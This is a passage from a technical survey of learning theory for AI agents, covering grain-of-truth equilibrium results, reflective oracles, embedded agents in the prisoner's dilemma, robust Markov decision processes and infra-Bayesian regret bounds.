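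Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat removes this property. An agent that has defected and met defection in return may be facing tit for tat, so it can benefit from cooperating again. Neither tit for tat nor any $g_n$ cooperates right after the opponent has defected.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, observe each other's moves, know their own payoffs, and play a best reply to their beliefs. They proved that if all the players have a grain of truth, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1, there is a time after which the players play almost as they would in some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

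The first of the proof's two parts concerns prediction. If a player gives the others' true strategies weight $w$, the expected errors of its forecasts, measured by relative entropy, add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ over the whole infinite game. For $w=0.001$ the bound is 6.9, so the forecast for the next round is off by more than 0.1 in at most about 345 rounds on average. Forecasts of the entire future also converge to the truth.

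These forecasts are reliable only for histories that occur. Suppose two patient players always cooperate, and each believes that the other is probably playing grim trigger but may be cooperating unconditionally. Neither ever tests this belief. Their strategies are not an equilibrium, since either player could defect without being punished. But if both played grim trigger, they would make the same moves, and their strategies would be an equilibrium. The second part of the proof generalizes this example by constructing an equilibrium with the same course of play, in which the others respond to a deviation as the deviating player expected.

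The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. They could both defect forever, or cooperate forever under the threat of retaliation.

### Two impossibility results

For decades the theorem had few applications, because nobody knew a large class with a grain of truth and several results suggested that none existed. John Nachbar published two of them, in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize them as a conflict between four conditions on a class of strategies:

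- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: for some $\varepsilon>0$ and every randomized strategy in the class, the class contains a deterministic strategy whose every move has probability above $\varepsilon$ under the randomized one.
- Consistency: each player always has an $\varepsilon$-best reply in the class.

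Matching pennies shows why they conflict. Suppose $\pi$ is the matcher's $\varepsilon$-best reply. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy $\pi'$ whose moves always have probability above $\varepsilon$ under $\pi$. By symmetry, it also contains an evader that always shows the opposite of what $\pi'$ would show. The matcher should learn to predict this evader and match it. But $\pi$ keeps showing the wrong side with probability above $\varepsilon$, so it is not an $\varepsilon$-best reply.

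Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) obtained a different result by adding a small random number to each payoff. If these numbers come from a continuous distribution, the players in matching pennies fail, with probability 1, to learn to predict each other. A player who maximizes expected reward randomizes between two actions only if they have exactly the same expected value. Such ties have probability zero, so both players act deterministically. A player who could predict a deterministic opponent would exploit it, and the exploited player would then be predicting badly or acting against its own beliefs.

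Both results depend on how players come to randomize. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, so it has no reason of its own to randomize, but matching pennies has an equilibrium only if the players randomize.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which supply the missing randomness. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it, whereas a halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs.

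Each question names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins and consult the oracle. The answer has to obey two rules:

1. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the answer is yes.
2. If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the answer is no.

In all other cases the oracle may answer either way, or at random.

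The obvious threat to the oracle's consistency is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. Suppose $T$ queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle says yes with probability $q$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ is above one half, the oracle must always say yes, but then $T$ never outputs 1. If $1-q$ is below one half, the oracle must always say no, but then $T$ always outputs 1. The only consistent value is therefore $q=1/2$, which makes $T$ output 1 with probability exactly one half, where the oracle may give either answer. If $T$ uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must say yes with probability 0.7.

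The rules also allow programs that never stop. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for $p$ below 0.2 and no for $p$ above 0.5. In between, it can answer either way, so it can assign the missing 0.3 to either output. Wyeth and colleagues require a single threshold in this range at which the answers change from yes to no. Ten questions narrow the threshold to an interval of length 1/1024. Using the threshold as the probability of outputting 1 gives every program a proper probability distribution over outputs, so a list of all programs becomes a list of complete strategies.

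One oracle has to satisfy the rules for all questions at once. Any assignment of answer probabilities to questions determines how every program behaves, and therefore which answers the rules allow. For each question, the rules either fix the probability of a yes at 1, fix it at 0, or allow any value from 0 to 1. A fixed-point theorem of the kind John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist then shows that at least one assignment gives every question a probability that the rules allow under that assignment, so such an oracle exists.

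This proof gives no method for finding the oracle, but Leike and colleagues supply one:

1. Arrange all possible questions in a list.
2. At stage $k$, write a table of answers to the first $k$ questions, with probabilities in multiples of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the programs in these questions for $k$ steps, using the table as the oracle, and reject the table if the results break a rule.
4. Extend the table to stage $k+1$. If no extension passes, return to an earlier stage and try another table.

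Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search returns to any stage only finitely often and its answers converge. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, meaning an algorithm can approximate it ever more closely but without giving a bound on the remaining error.

A reflective oracle cannot decide which programs halt. If it could, a program could use that ability to calculate a limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself, instead of asking for it, and then reliably do the opposite.

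### Best replies inside the class

Section 6 explained why no algorithm can settle on AIXI's next action, since it may never find out whether two actions are exactly tied. A reflective oracle removes this difficulty. Suppose an agent values action $\alpha$ at 0.6 and action $\beta$ at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}=0.55$$

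and asks whether this probability exceeds one half. The answer is yes, so it takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal anyway.

These random answers also produce the coin tosses required in matching pennies. Suppose both players know each other's programs and care only about the current round. If the evader showed heads with probability above one half, the matcher would certainly show heads, so the evader would show tails, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes probabilities below one half and applies to the matcher too. The oracle's answers must therefore make both players show heads with probability exactly one half. More generally, Leike and colleagues prove that every computable multiplayer game has a Nash equilibrium whose strategies are limit-computable and optimal even after histories that never occur.

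These players know each other's strategies, whereas learners have to discover them. The class of all strategies that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can carry out includes every computable strategy. It also contains a suitable mixture of the whole class and a best reply to that mixture. A player whose prior is this mixture therefore assigns positive probability to opponents who reason exactly as it does.

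In 2016, Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied immediately, provided that the players know the game and know that all the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the 2016 paper did not construct the class of strategies or prove that it met the theorem's conditions, and they supply both the construction and the proof. They add that players need not know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies with heavy discounting, their players come to show heads about half the time.

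Nachbar's result does not apply to this class because the class violates purity. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round $t$ about what the $t$-th program on the list is likely to do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy appears somewhere on the list, and in the round matching its position it makes a move that the oracle-querying strategy never makes there. Therefore, no deterministic strategy can imitate the oracle-querying strategy in every round, even approximately.

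Foster and Young's result does not apply because the players' payoffs must be computable. There are only countably many computable payoffs, so a continuous distribution gives them probability zero. The oracle's treatment of programs that never stop also affects the exact values in the mixture, so the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. The impossibility result still holds for arbitrary real payoffs, so the reflective solution depends on excluding almost all of them.

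### Games that the players do not know

A grain of truth is not enough when the players must also learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that don't know they are playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the evader always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the evader one third, although either could win every round by changing its strategy. Neither does, because both have dogmatic priors (Section 6) that lead them to expect zero reward forever if they deviate.

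An evader who knew the payoffs would not accept one third, because tossing a coin guarantees it an average of one half against any opponent. A player who knows the game can rule out some of the harm it might otherwise fear from trying something else.

Thompson sampling overcomes such priors because it explores more. Leike and colleagues consider agents whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program can produce with the help of the shared oracle. These agents need not initially know the rules, or even that other agents exist. If they all use Thompson sampling, the probability that a given agent's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply tends to 1. This holds for any computable game, including a single endless game that never repeats, and the strategies are limit-computable.

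This convergence is weaker than the equilibrium among fully informed players. The agents learn little about histories that never occur, so they may be wrong about how others would respond to a deviation. Like asymptotic optimality in Section 6, a best reply takes past mistakes as given.

Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that the agent be able to calculate them to any desired accuracy. Otherwise the agent may fail to draw a hypothesis and never act. The usual prior $2^{-K(\nu)}$ does not qualify because its weights sum to less than 1.

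### An agent that counts itself as part of the environment

Until this point each agent has treated its own policy as separate from the environment it learns about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the separation. Its hypotheses are universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore predicts its own behaviour, and updates its beliefs after acting as well as after observing:

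$$w(\lambda\mid h_{t-1}a_t)\;\propto\;w(\lambda\mid h_{t-1})\,\lambda(a_t\mid h_{t-1}).$$

In Section 1, the agent's action probabilities cancelled when it compared two environments, but here they do not, because a universe can link the agent's policy to the policies of other agents. If two players might be running the same program, each player's move is evidence about the other's. When the prior treats policy and environment as independent, this link disappears, and an embedded agent that plans optimally acts like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

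The paper's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that do not know they are identical and care only about the current round. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

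Suppose both have defected for $k$ rounds, and let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects for that long against a defector. Two copies require one such policy, and two independent players require two. The probability that the other is a copy has therefore risen to

$$\beta=\frac{\alpha m_k}{\alpha m_k+(1-\alpha)m_k^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}.$$

Let $c$ be the probability that an independent opponent cooperates next. The agent expects $2\beta+2(1-\beta)c$ if it cooperates and $1+2(1-\beta)c$ if it defects, so it cooperates once $\beta$ exceeds 1/2. For $\alpha=0.1$, this happens when $m_k$ falls below 1/9, and both agents then cooperate forever. If always defecting has a prior weight of 1/8, however, $m_k$ stays above 1/9 and both agents defect forever.

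The calculation relies on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. Because the moves are simultaneous and neither affects the other, on the causal view defecting gains a point whatever the other player does. The paper adopts the evidential view because it allows this cooperation and fits models that predict actions and observations together, though these reasons would not persuade a causal decision theorist.

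Equilibrium concepts change accordingly. The next table compares them for games with known payoffs.

| Equilibrium | What each player's strategy is a best reply to | Allows cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' actual strategies, held fixed | No |
| Subjective Nash | Beliefs that fit actual play, with the others' current moves independent of its own | No |
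| Subjective embedded | Beliefs that fit actual play and may link the others' moves to its own | Yes |
| Embedded | Actual play, with a shared account of how strategies depend on each other | Yes |

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in the last two cases if each player believes the other cooperates exactly when they themselves do. Since both cooperate, neither sees evidence against this belief. In repeated games, embedded agents with a grain of truth approach subjective embedded equilibria if their beliefs don't rule out any history in advance. If all players also have the same mixture over universes, they approach embedded equilibria.

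In general games with unknown rewards, the subjective equilibrium concepts exclude almost nothing. The paper proves that any deterministic policies form both a subjective embedded equilibrium and a subjective Nash equilibrium under some beliefs, because an agent can always believe that an untried action leads to disaster. In these games, even an ordinary Bayesian agent can cooperate with its twin if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its current move. The agent then falsely believes that its move causes its twin's move.

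The case for embedded agents therefore depends largely on their priors. A simplicity prior favours universes with similar agents, since one 100-bit program can describe two copies of an agent, while two unrelated 100-bit programs take about 200 bits. The weight this gives to cooperation in a particular game depends on the details, as the threshold for $\alpha$ shows.

Embedded agents need a grain of truth, meaning that their prior must give nonzero probability to the true universe, which contains the agents themselves. The paper achieves this with reflective oracles, and also with a new oracle that answers questions about the agents' own universal mixture. When a program might run forever, the new oracle never assigns the probability of that to some output. However, it requires all agents to share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

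### The shared oracle and real agents

The grain of truth results show that logic alone does not prevent equally powerful agents from modeling each other. The diagonal argument works only if a forecast is definite enough for the other player to contradict, and a reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in exactly the cases where a definite answer could be contradicted.

Computing the forecasts is a greater obstacle than gathering enough experience to make them accurate. For an opponent whose program has 1,000 bits and a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the bound on prediction errors allows about 34,700 rounds in which the forecast is off by more than 0.1. But the forecasts come from a mixture over all programs, which is uncomputable. An actual machine can only approximate the oracle, and it has no way to determine how wrong its current answers are. The theorems also give no rate at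 which approximate players would approach an equilibrium.

The players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they differ in how they resolve ties and what outputs they assign to programs that never stop. If two agents use different oracles, neither agent's strategy is guaranteed to belong to the other's class. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for real agents in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent that models itself and a computable environment avoids this problem, because it can use any reflective oracle and the environment doesn't need one.

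People and computers have limited time to think, so when equally powerful agents reason about each other's reasoning, they have to stop somewhere. Reflective oracles are one idealized model of how this reasoning stops. Another approach is to learn only laws that constrain the other agent's behaviour, without modelling the agent fully (see Section 8).

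## Robust models and infra-Bayesianism

An agent can plan for an environment it cannot describe exactly if it knows some limits on what the environment may do. Operations researchers have studied such problems since 1973 and call them robust Markov decision processes. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses similar models as hypotheses, so an agent can learn which limits hold.

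### Nature picks the transitions

In a robust Markov decision process, the current state and action determine a set of distributions over the next state instead of a single one, and a second player, nature, picks one of them. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward against the worst choices nature can make.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example with three states. From the start state, the agent moves to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0, and then returns to the start state. The agent has two actions in the start state. The first leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, and nature picks $p$.

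If nature picks a new $p$ between 0 and 1 on every visit, this is the guessing game of Section 1, and the most the agent can guarantee is reaching the good state half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, that guarantee is worth 2.37, compared with 4.74 for reaching the good state every time.

A robust Markov decision process is therefore a zero-sum stochastic game, a kind of game that Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953. In each state, the choices of two players determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state, and one player gains what the other loses. Here the agent chooses the action and nature chooses the distribution. If $\mathcal{P}_s$ is the set of choices open to nature in state $s$, the value of that state satisfies

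$$v(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a \pi_s(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big).$$

An algorithm can start from any guess for $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, 44 passes are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and the agent's rewards negated.

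Nature's power depends on whether it can choose each action's distribution separately. In Grand-Clément's example, a single $p$ governs both actions, so nature can make one action worse only by making the other better. If nature could set the two probabilities separately, it would make both actions lead to the bad state, and the agent would earn nothing. Nature would then be like an opponent that sees the agent's guess before replying.

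The value also depends on whether nature can change its choice later. Suppose it must permanently choose either $p=0$ or $p=1$. The agent can toss a coin on the first visit, see where it ends up, and reach the good state on every later visit. This policy has a value of 4.29, far more than the 2.37 that a policy without memory can guarantee. But if nature may also fix $p$ at one half, the agent has nothing to learn and the value drops back to 2.37. Grand-Clément proves in general that if the sets are convex and nature's choices in different states are independent, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, so an agent with a single robust model of this kind can plan but gains nothing from learning.

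### What independent choices cost

The equation for $v(s)$ requires that nature's choice in one state not restrict its choices in others. Researchers call this condition rectangularity because the set of all combined choices is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. A model is s-rectangular if nature chooses independently in each state, and sa-rectangular if it also chooses independently for each action. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, relates this difference to what nature knows about the agent's action when nature commits to a choice.

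Rectangularity can make a model too pessimistic. Suppose an agent passes through two states and receives 1 with probability $p$ in the first and with probability $1-p$ in the second, where $p$ is unknown. Its expected total is 1 whatever $p$ is. A rectangular model discards the connection between the states, so nature can choose $p=0$ in the first and $p=1$ in the second, and the worst case becomes 0. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes two weaker conditions, s-rectangularity and r-rectangularity, that researchers have proposed because sa-rectangular models can lead to overly conservative policies. Under r-rectangularity, a small number of shared factors determine all the transitions.

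Dropping the condition altogether makes even a fixed policy hard to evaluate. Grand-Clément proves this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. No known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. In the proof, each point becomes a state, and the agent has no choices to make and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting point. Nature picks the transition probabilities along the network's connections, but those leading into each state must add up to 1, as must those leading out.

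Nature minimizes the agent's reward by keeping the agent away from the starting point for as long as possible. Under the constraint on incoming probabilities, the average time until the agent returns cannot exceed the number of points $n$. The agent's discounted reward is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and nature can reduce it to this value only if a Hamiltonian cycle exists. A fast method for computing the worst case would thus also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. If nature's choices at different points were independent, it would avoid the starting point wherever the connections allowed.

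*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the problem stays hard even when nature's choices form a convex polyhedron. But *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets that limit the total deviation from an estimated model, and argues that a known hardness proof does not cover them because it requires sets too large for practical use.

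Engineers usually build the set of possible transition probabilities around an estimate from data. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the worst-case guarantee on reward holds with at least 95% probability.

### Laws and Murphy

An infra-Bayesian agent has several hypotheses about which constraints the environment obeys. Each hypothesis is a law, which gives a set of distributions for every state and action. Each set must be convex and include its boundary, but these requirements don't affect worst-case expected rewards. The agent may not see the state directly. An imagined adversary, whom the literature calls Murphy, knows the agent's policy and picks a distribution from the allowed set at every step to minimize the agent's total reward. A law thus resembles an assumption in reactive synthesis (Section 3), since both are sets of environment strategies, but a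 law's constraints can involve probabilities.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one possible law is that the opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.9 in any round after the agent has cooperated. The law doesn't restrict what the opponent does after the agent defects. From the second round on, always cooperating guarantees an expected 2.7 points per round, while always defecting guarantees only 1. Tit for tat obeys this law, and so can opponents too complex for the agent to simulate.

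An agent that plans for the worst case needs a new rule for updating on observations, because ordinary conditioning can make it abandon a good plan. Suppose Murphy has chosen between two worlds, A and B, and a light then turns red or green with equal probability. If the light is red, the agent receives 10 in A and 0 in B. If it is green, the agent can pick $x$, which pays 0 in A and 4 in B, or $y$, which pays 1 in both. Before the light comes on, planning to pick $x$ is worth 5 in A and 2 in B, while planning to pick $y$ is worth 5.5 in A and 0.5 in B. The agent should therefore plan to pick $x$, which is worth at least 2, while $y$ could be worth only 0.5. But an agent that sees green and considers only the remaining payoffs would switch to $y$, because $x$ might pay 0 and $y$ always pays 1.

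Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the reversal by keeping a record of what the agent would have received in the branches that did not occur. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each element of the agent's belief as a probability distribution $\mu$ with a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. Its value for a reward function $f$ is

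$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]+b.$$

After a green light, worlds A and B both have weight one half, but A has an offset of 5 and B has an offset of 0. In the worst case, picking $x$ is still worth 2 and picking $y$ is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. If each belief contains only one element, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

### Regret against the maximin value

Learning a law means doing about as well as an agent that knew the law from the start and prepared for the worst it allows. Let $v_M$ be the highest expected reward per round that a policy can secure under law $M$. In the setting of Appel and Kosoy, where the law constrains each round separately, the regret over $T$ rounds is

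$$R_T(\pi,M)=\max_{\nu\text{ obeys }M}\Big(T\,v_M-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big).$$

The regret in Section 1 compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment. Here, the benchmark is what the law guarantees, so an agent in a favorable environment can earn much more than the benchmark.

The simplest laws are infra-bandits, in which the allowed set depends only on the current action. Matolcsi's essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with three observations. After action X, observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31%. After action Y, the only constraint is that observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. If observation 1 is very bad, the agent should choose X, because after Y Murphy could make observation 1 certain.

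Every finite class of infra-bandits is learnable. To prove it, suppose there are $k$ actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent tries each action $n$ times, then always plays the action with the highest average reward so far. Let $a^*$ be the action whose lowest allowed expected reward under the true law is highest, and let $v^*$ be that reward.

1. Whatever Murphy does, each play of $a^*$ has an expected reward of at least $v^*$, given everything that has happened so far. By the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far sums of bounded random quantities stray from their expectations, the average over $m$ plays falls below $v^*-\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, the probability that this happens at any time after the trial phase is at most $1/T$.
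2. As long as it does not happen, any action the agent picks after the trial phase has an average of at least $v^*-\varepsilon$ at that moment, since its average is at least as high as that of $a^*$. Murphy can make a poor action look good only by paying out good rewards for it. If the rewards stop, the average falls and the agent switches.
3. The last play of an action can lower its total by at most 1 relative to this level. An action the agent drops after the trial phase costs at most $n$.

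Adding up the losses gives

$$R_T\le kn+T\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}+k+1.$$

With $n=T^{2/3}$, the regret bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret goes to zero. For two actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 57,200, or 0.057 per round.

The policy never uses the list of laws, so it learns every class of infra-bandits with these actions, finite or infinite. Exp3 from Section 4 learns them faster. Its external regret is measured against what $a^*$ would have earned after each actual history, which is at least $v^*$ per round in expectation. Exp3's regret bound of 1,665 for two actions and a million rounds therefore applies here too.

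Infra-bandits are too coarse for environments whose reactions matter. In the painkiller example of Section 4, the only limits that hold every day are a loss of 0.1 to 1 for abstaining and 0 to 0.9 for taking the drug. Taking the drug has the better worst case, so an agent with only these laws may lose 0.9 a day. A law whose state records whether the patient took the drug yesterday lets the agent secure a loss of 0.1. Kosoy has proved that laws with finitely many states are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does.

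### A weaker form of realizability

The true environment only has to obey one of the laws, even if it is not itself among the agent's hypotheses. The guaranteed payoff is that law's maximin value. Every environment obeys the law that allows everything, but in the prisoner's dilemma this law guarantees only one point per round. Realizability is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer can weigh how informative a law is against how easy it is to learn or how likely it is to be true.

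Traps remain as harmful as before. An ordinary environment is a law in which each set contains a single distribution, so the heaven-and-hell environments of Section 1 are also an unlearnable class of laws.

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine many laws by giving each a prior weight and maximizing the weighted average of their worst-case rewards. If the class is countable and learnable and every law has positive weight, this agent learns the class as its horizon grows. The agent assumes the worst within each law, but it need not prepare for every conceivable disaster, because some laws in the prior limit how probable a disaster is. Finding the optimal policy for such a prior is usually intractable.

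### A decision-estimation coefficient for sets

In Appel and Kosoy's setting, nature may react to past play and change its behaviour over time. An "action" can be a policy for a whole episode, and the "observation" can be the resulting sequence of states and rewards, so their theory also covers episodic reinforcement learning.

Their regret bounds extend the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that assign a single distribution to each action. Suppose an agent has an estimate of its environment and draws its action from a distribution $p$. If a model's predictions differ clearly from the estimate for actions that are likely under $p$, the agent will soon be able to tell the two apart from the data. This takes longer when the predictions are close, so $p$ should have low regret under that model. The coefficient is the regret that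 remains under the best choice of $p$.

For laws, closeness has to be one-sided. An estimate fits a law if the estimated distribution lies inside the law's set, however large the set is. If the estimate gives an observation probability 0.6, its distance from a law that allows 0.5 to 0.7 is zero. A law that allows 0.7 to 0.9 is at a squared distance of about 0.0055, measured by the Hellinger distance $D$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With $\bar M$ for the estimate and $\mathcal{H}$ for the class of laws, Appel and Kosoy define

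$$\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H},\bar M)=\min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[v_M-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ gives the probabilities of the actions $a$, $\mu$ assigns weights to the laws $M$, and $f^{\bar M}(a)$ is the reward the estimate predicts for $a$. The weights may add up to less than 1. A law at twice the permitted squared distance can therefore count at half weight, whereas a strict cutoff would exclude it.

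The algorithm computes an estimate in every round and draws its action from the minimizing $p$. Let $\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}$ be the coefficient for the worst possible estimate. The regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The term $\beta$ bounds the total squared distance between the estimates and the true law, $\alpha$ bounds how much the estimates overstate the rewards in total, and $\delta$ is the probability that a bound fails. Overstatement needs its own term because an estimate can be consistent with the law and still be too high. For example, if the law requires an average reward of at least 0.7 and the actual average is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the law but overstates the reward by 0.1.

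Appel and Kosoy obtain good estimates from a simulated prediction market. Each law has a bettor who profits if the law is true and the market's predictions violate it. Another bettor profits if the market overstates the rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. A bettor who kept winning would eventually need more than the total wealth, so the market cannot keep making either mistake. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of laws, $\beta$ is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$, about 12.2 for 1,000 laws and $\delta=0.01$.

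If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and accurate enough estimates are available, the agent's regret grows more slowly than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm achieves this. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, so the theory describes which classes are learnable more precisely than how fast an agent can learn them.

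For robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy derive a regret of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

up to logarithmic factors. They assume that nature has at least one way to play under which the expected reward for the rest of an episode never exceeds 1. The earlier bound by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, was of order $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$ and did not need this assumption, which accounts for one factor of $H$. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. For ten states and two actions, that means 20 million episodes. The algorithm behind it is also computationally inefficient.

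Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, explain why a natural approach, learning separately at each state and passing estimates of future losses back to earlier states, has trouble improving on the two-thirds power. Suppose the loss at a later state is 0 for the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 for the last 10,000. The running average stays below 0.01 to the end, so over those last 10,000 episodes the estimates passed to the earlier state total less than 100, while the actual losses total 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would reduce the delay but make the estimates noisier.

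Their algorithm instead maintains many candidate predictions of future losses and evaluates each by the loss of whole episodes. Against an opponent whose moves the agent never sees, its regret over $K$ episodes is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithmic factors. The benchmark is stricter than the maximin value, because it restricts nature in each state to strategies the opponent used there in some episode. The two square-root bounds are hard to compare directly, because Liu and colleagues count the states of each step separately and allow a loss of up to 1 per step. Their algorithm is also computationally inefficient, so learning efficiently at the square-root rate remains an open problem.

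### Why the best policy in hindsight is too strong a benchmark

When each choice is a policy for a whole episode, an agent can need exponentially many episodes to do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, the usual benchmark (Section 4). *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves this with a game that has one state and $H$ steps. In each step, the agent and the opponent each choose 0 or 1. The agent earns 1 if the two choices match in the last step, and earlier steps earn nothing.

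In each of $T$ episodes, the opponent plays a new sequence of $H$ random bits. The agent cannot predict the last bit, so it earns one half per episode on average. A policy chosen in hindsight can identify each episode by its first $H-1$ bits and look up the last bit in a stored table. If there are fewer than $2^{H-2}$ episodes, most of these openings occur only once, and the policy wins at least three quarters of the episodes on average. The agent's regret is therefore at least $T/4$. With $H = 32$, this bound holds for about a billion episodes.

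The game's maximin value is one half per episode, so an agent that tosses a coin has no regret relative to that value. Tian and colleagues had already switched to the maximin value as a benchmark for games with unobserved opponents, after showing that regret against the best response in hindsight is statistically hard to keep low.

### Good fortune that no law explains

Low regret for every law does not fully determine how the agent behaves in some environments. Matolcsi shows this with the bad habit from Section 1, in which the agent plays the worse action, here Y, until its observations stop alternating between 0 and 1. Action Y now adds 1 to the agent's loss and observation 1 adds 10, while action X and observation 0 add nothing. The observations do not depend on the actions.

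This policy has low regret for every infra-bandit law. If the law limits the probability of observation 1 to at most 99%, the alternation breaks after at most 200 bad rounds on average. If the law allows a higher probability, Murphy could keep up the alternation, but the agent would then lose only 6 per round on average, 5 from the observations and 1 from the habit, while Murphy can cause a loss of more than 9.9 per round by showing observation 1 almost every time. The worst case never triggers the habit, so the regret bound doesn't penalize the habit, and the failure from Section 1 remains possible.

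A more informative law can remove the habit without describing the sequence exactly. Suppose the agent plays Y as long as observation 1 appears at exactly the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. These make up about 60.8% of all positions. Now add a law that requires observation 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leaves the rest open, so Murphy can show observation 1 at most 66.7% of the time. Keeping to the square-free pattern reduces the agent's loss by 0.59 per round, but it triggers the habit, which adds 1. Murphy gains by triggering it, so an agent with this habit has high regret. The law only has to be precise enough that Murphy gives up less loss by keeping to the pattern than the habit adds.

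Matolcsi also tells a story about an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. The agent expects Murphy to give it rain and a stubbed toe. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, so it doesn't touch it. Then it finds a coin. Sunshine and a coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would not have allowed both just to trick it. None of the agent's laws explains what has happened, and its guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

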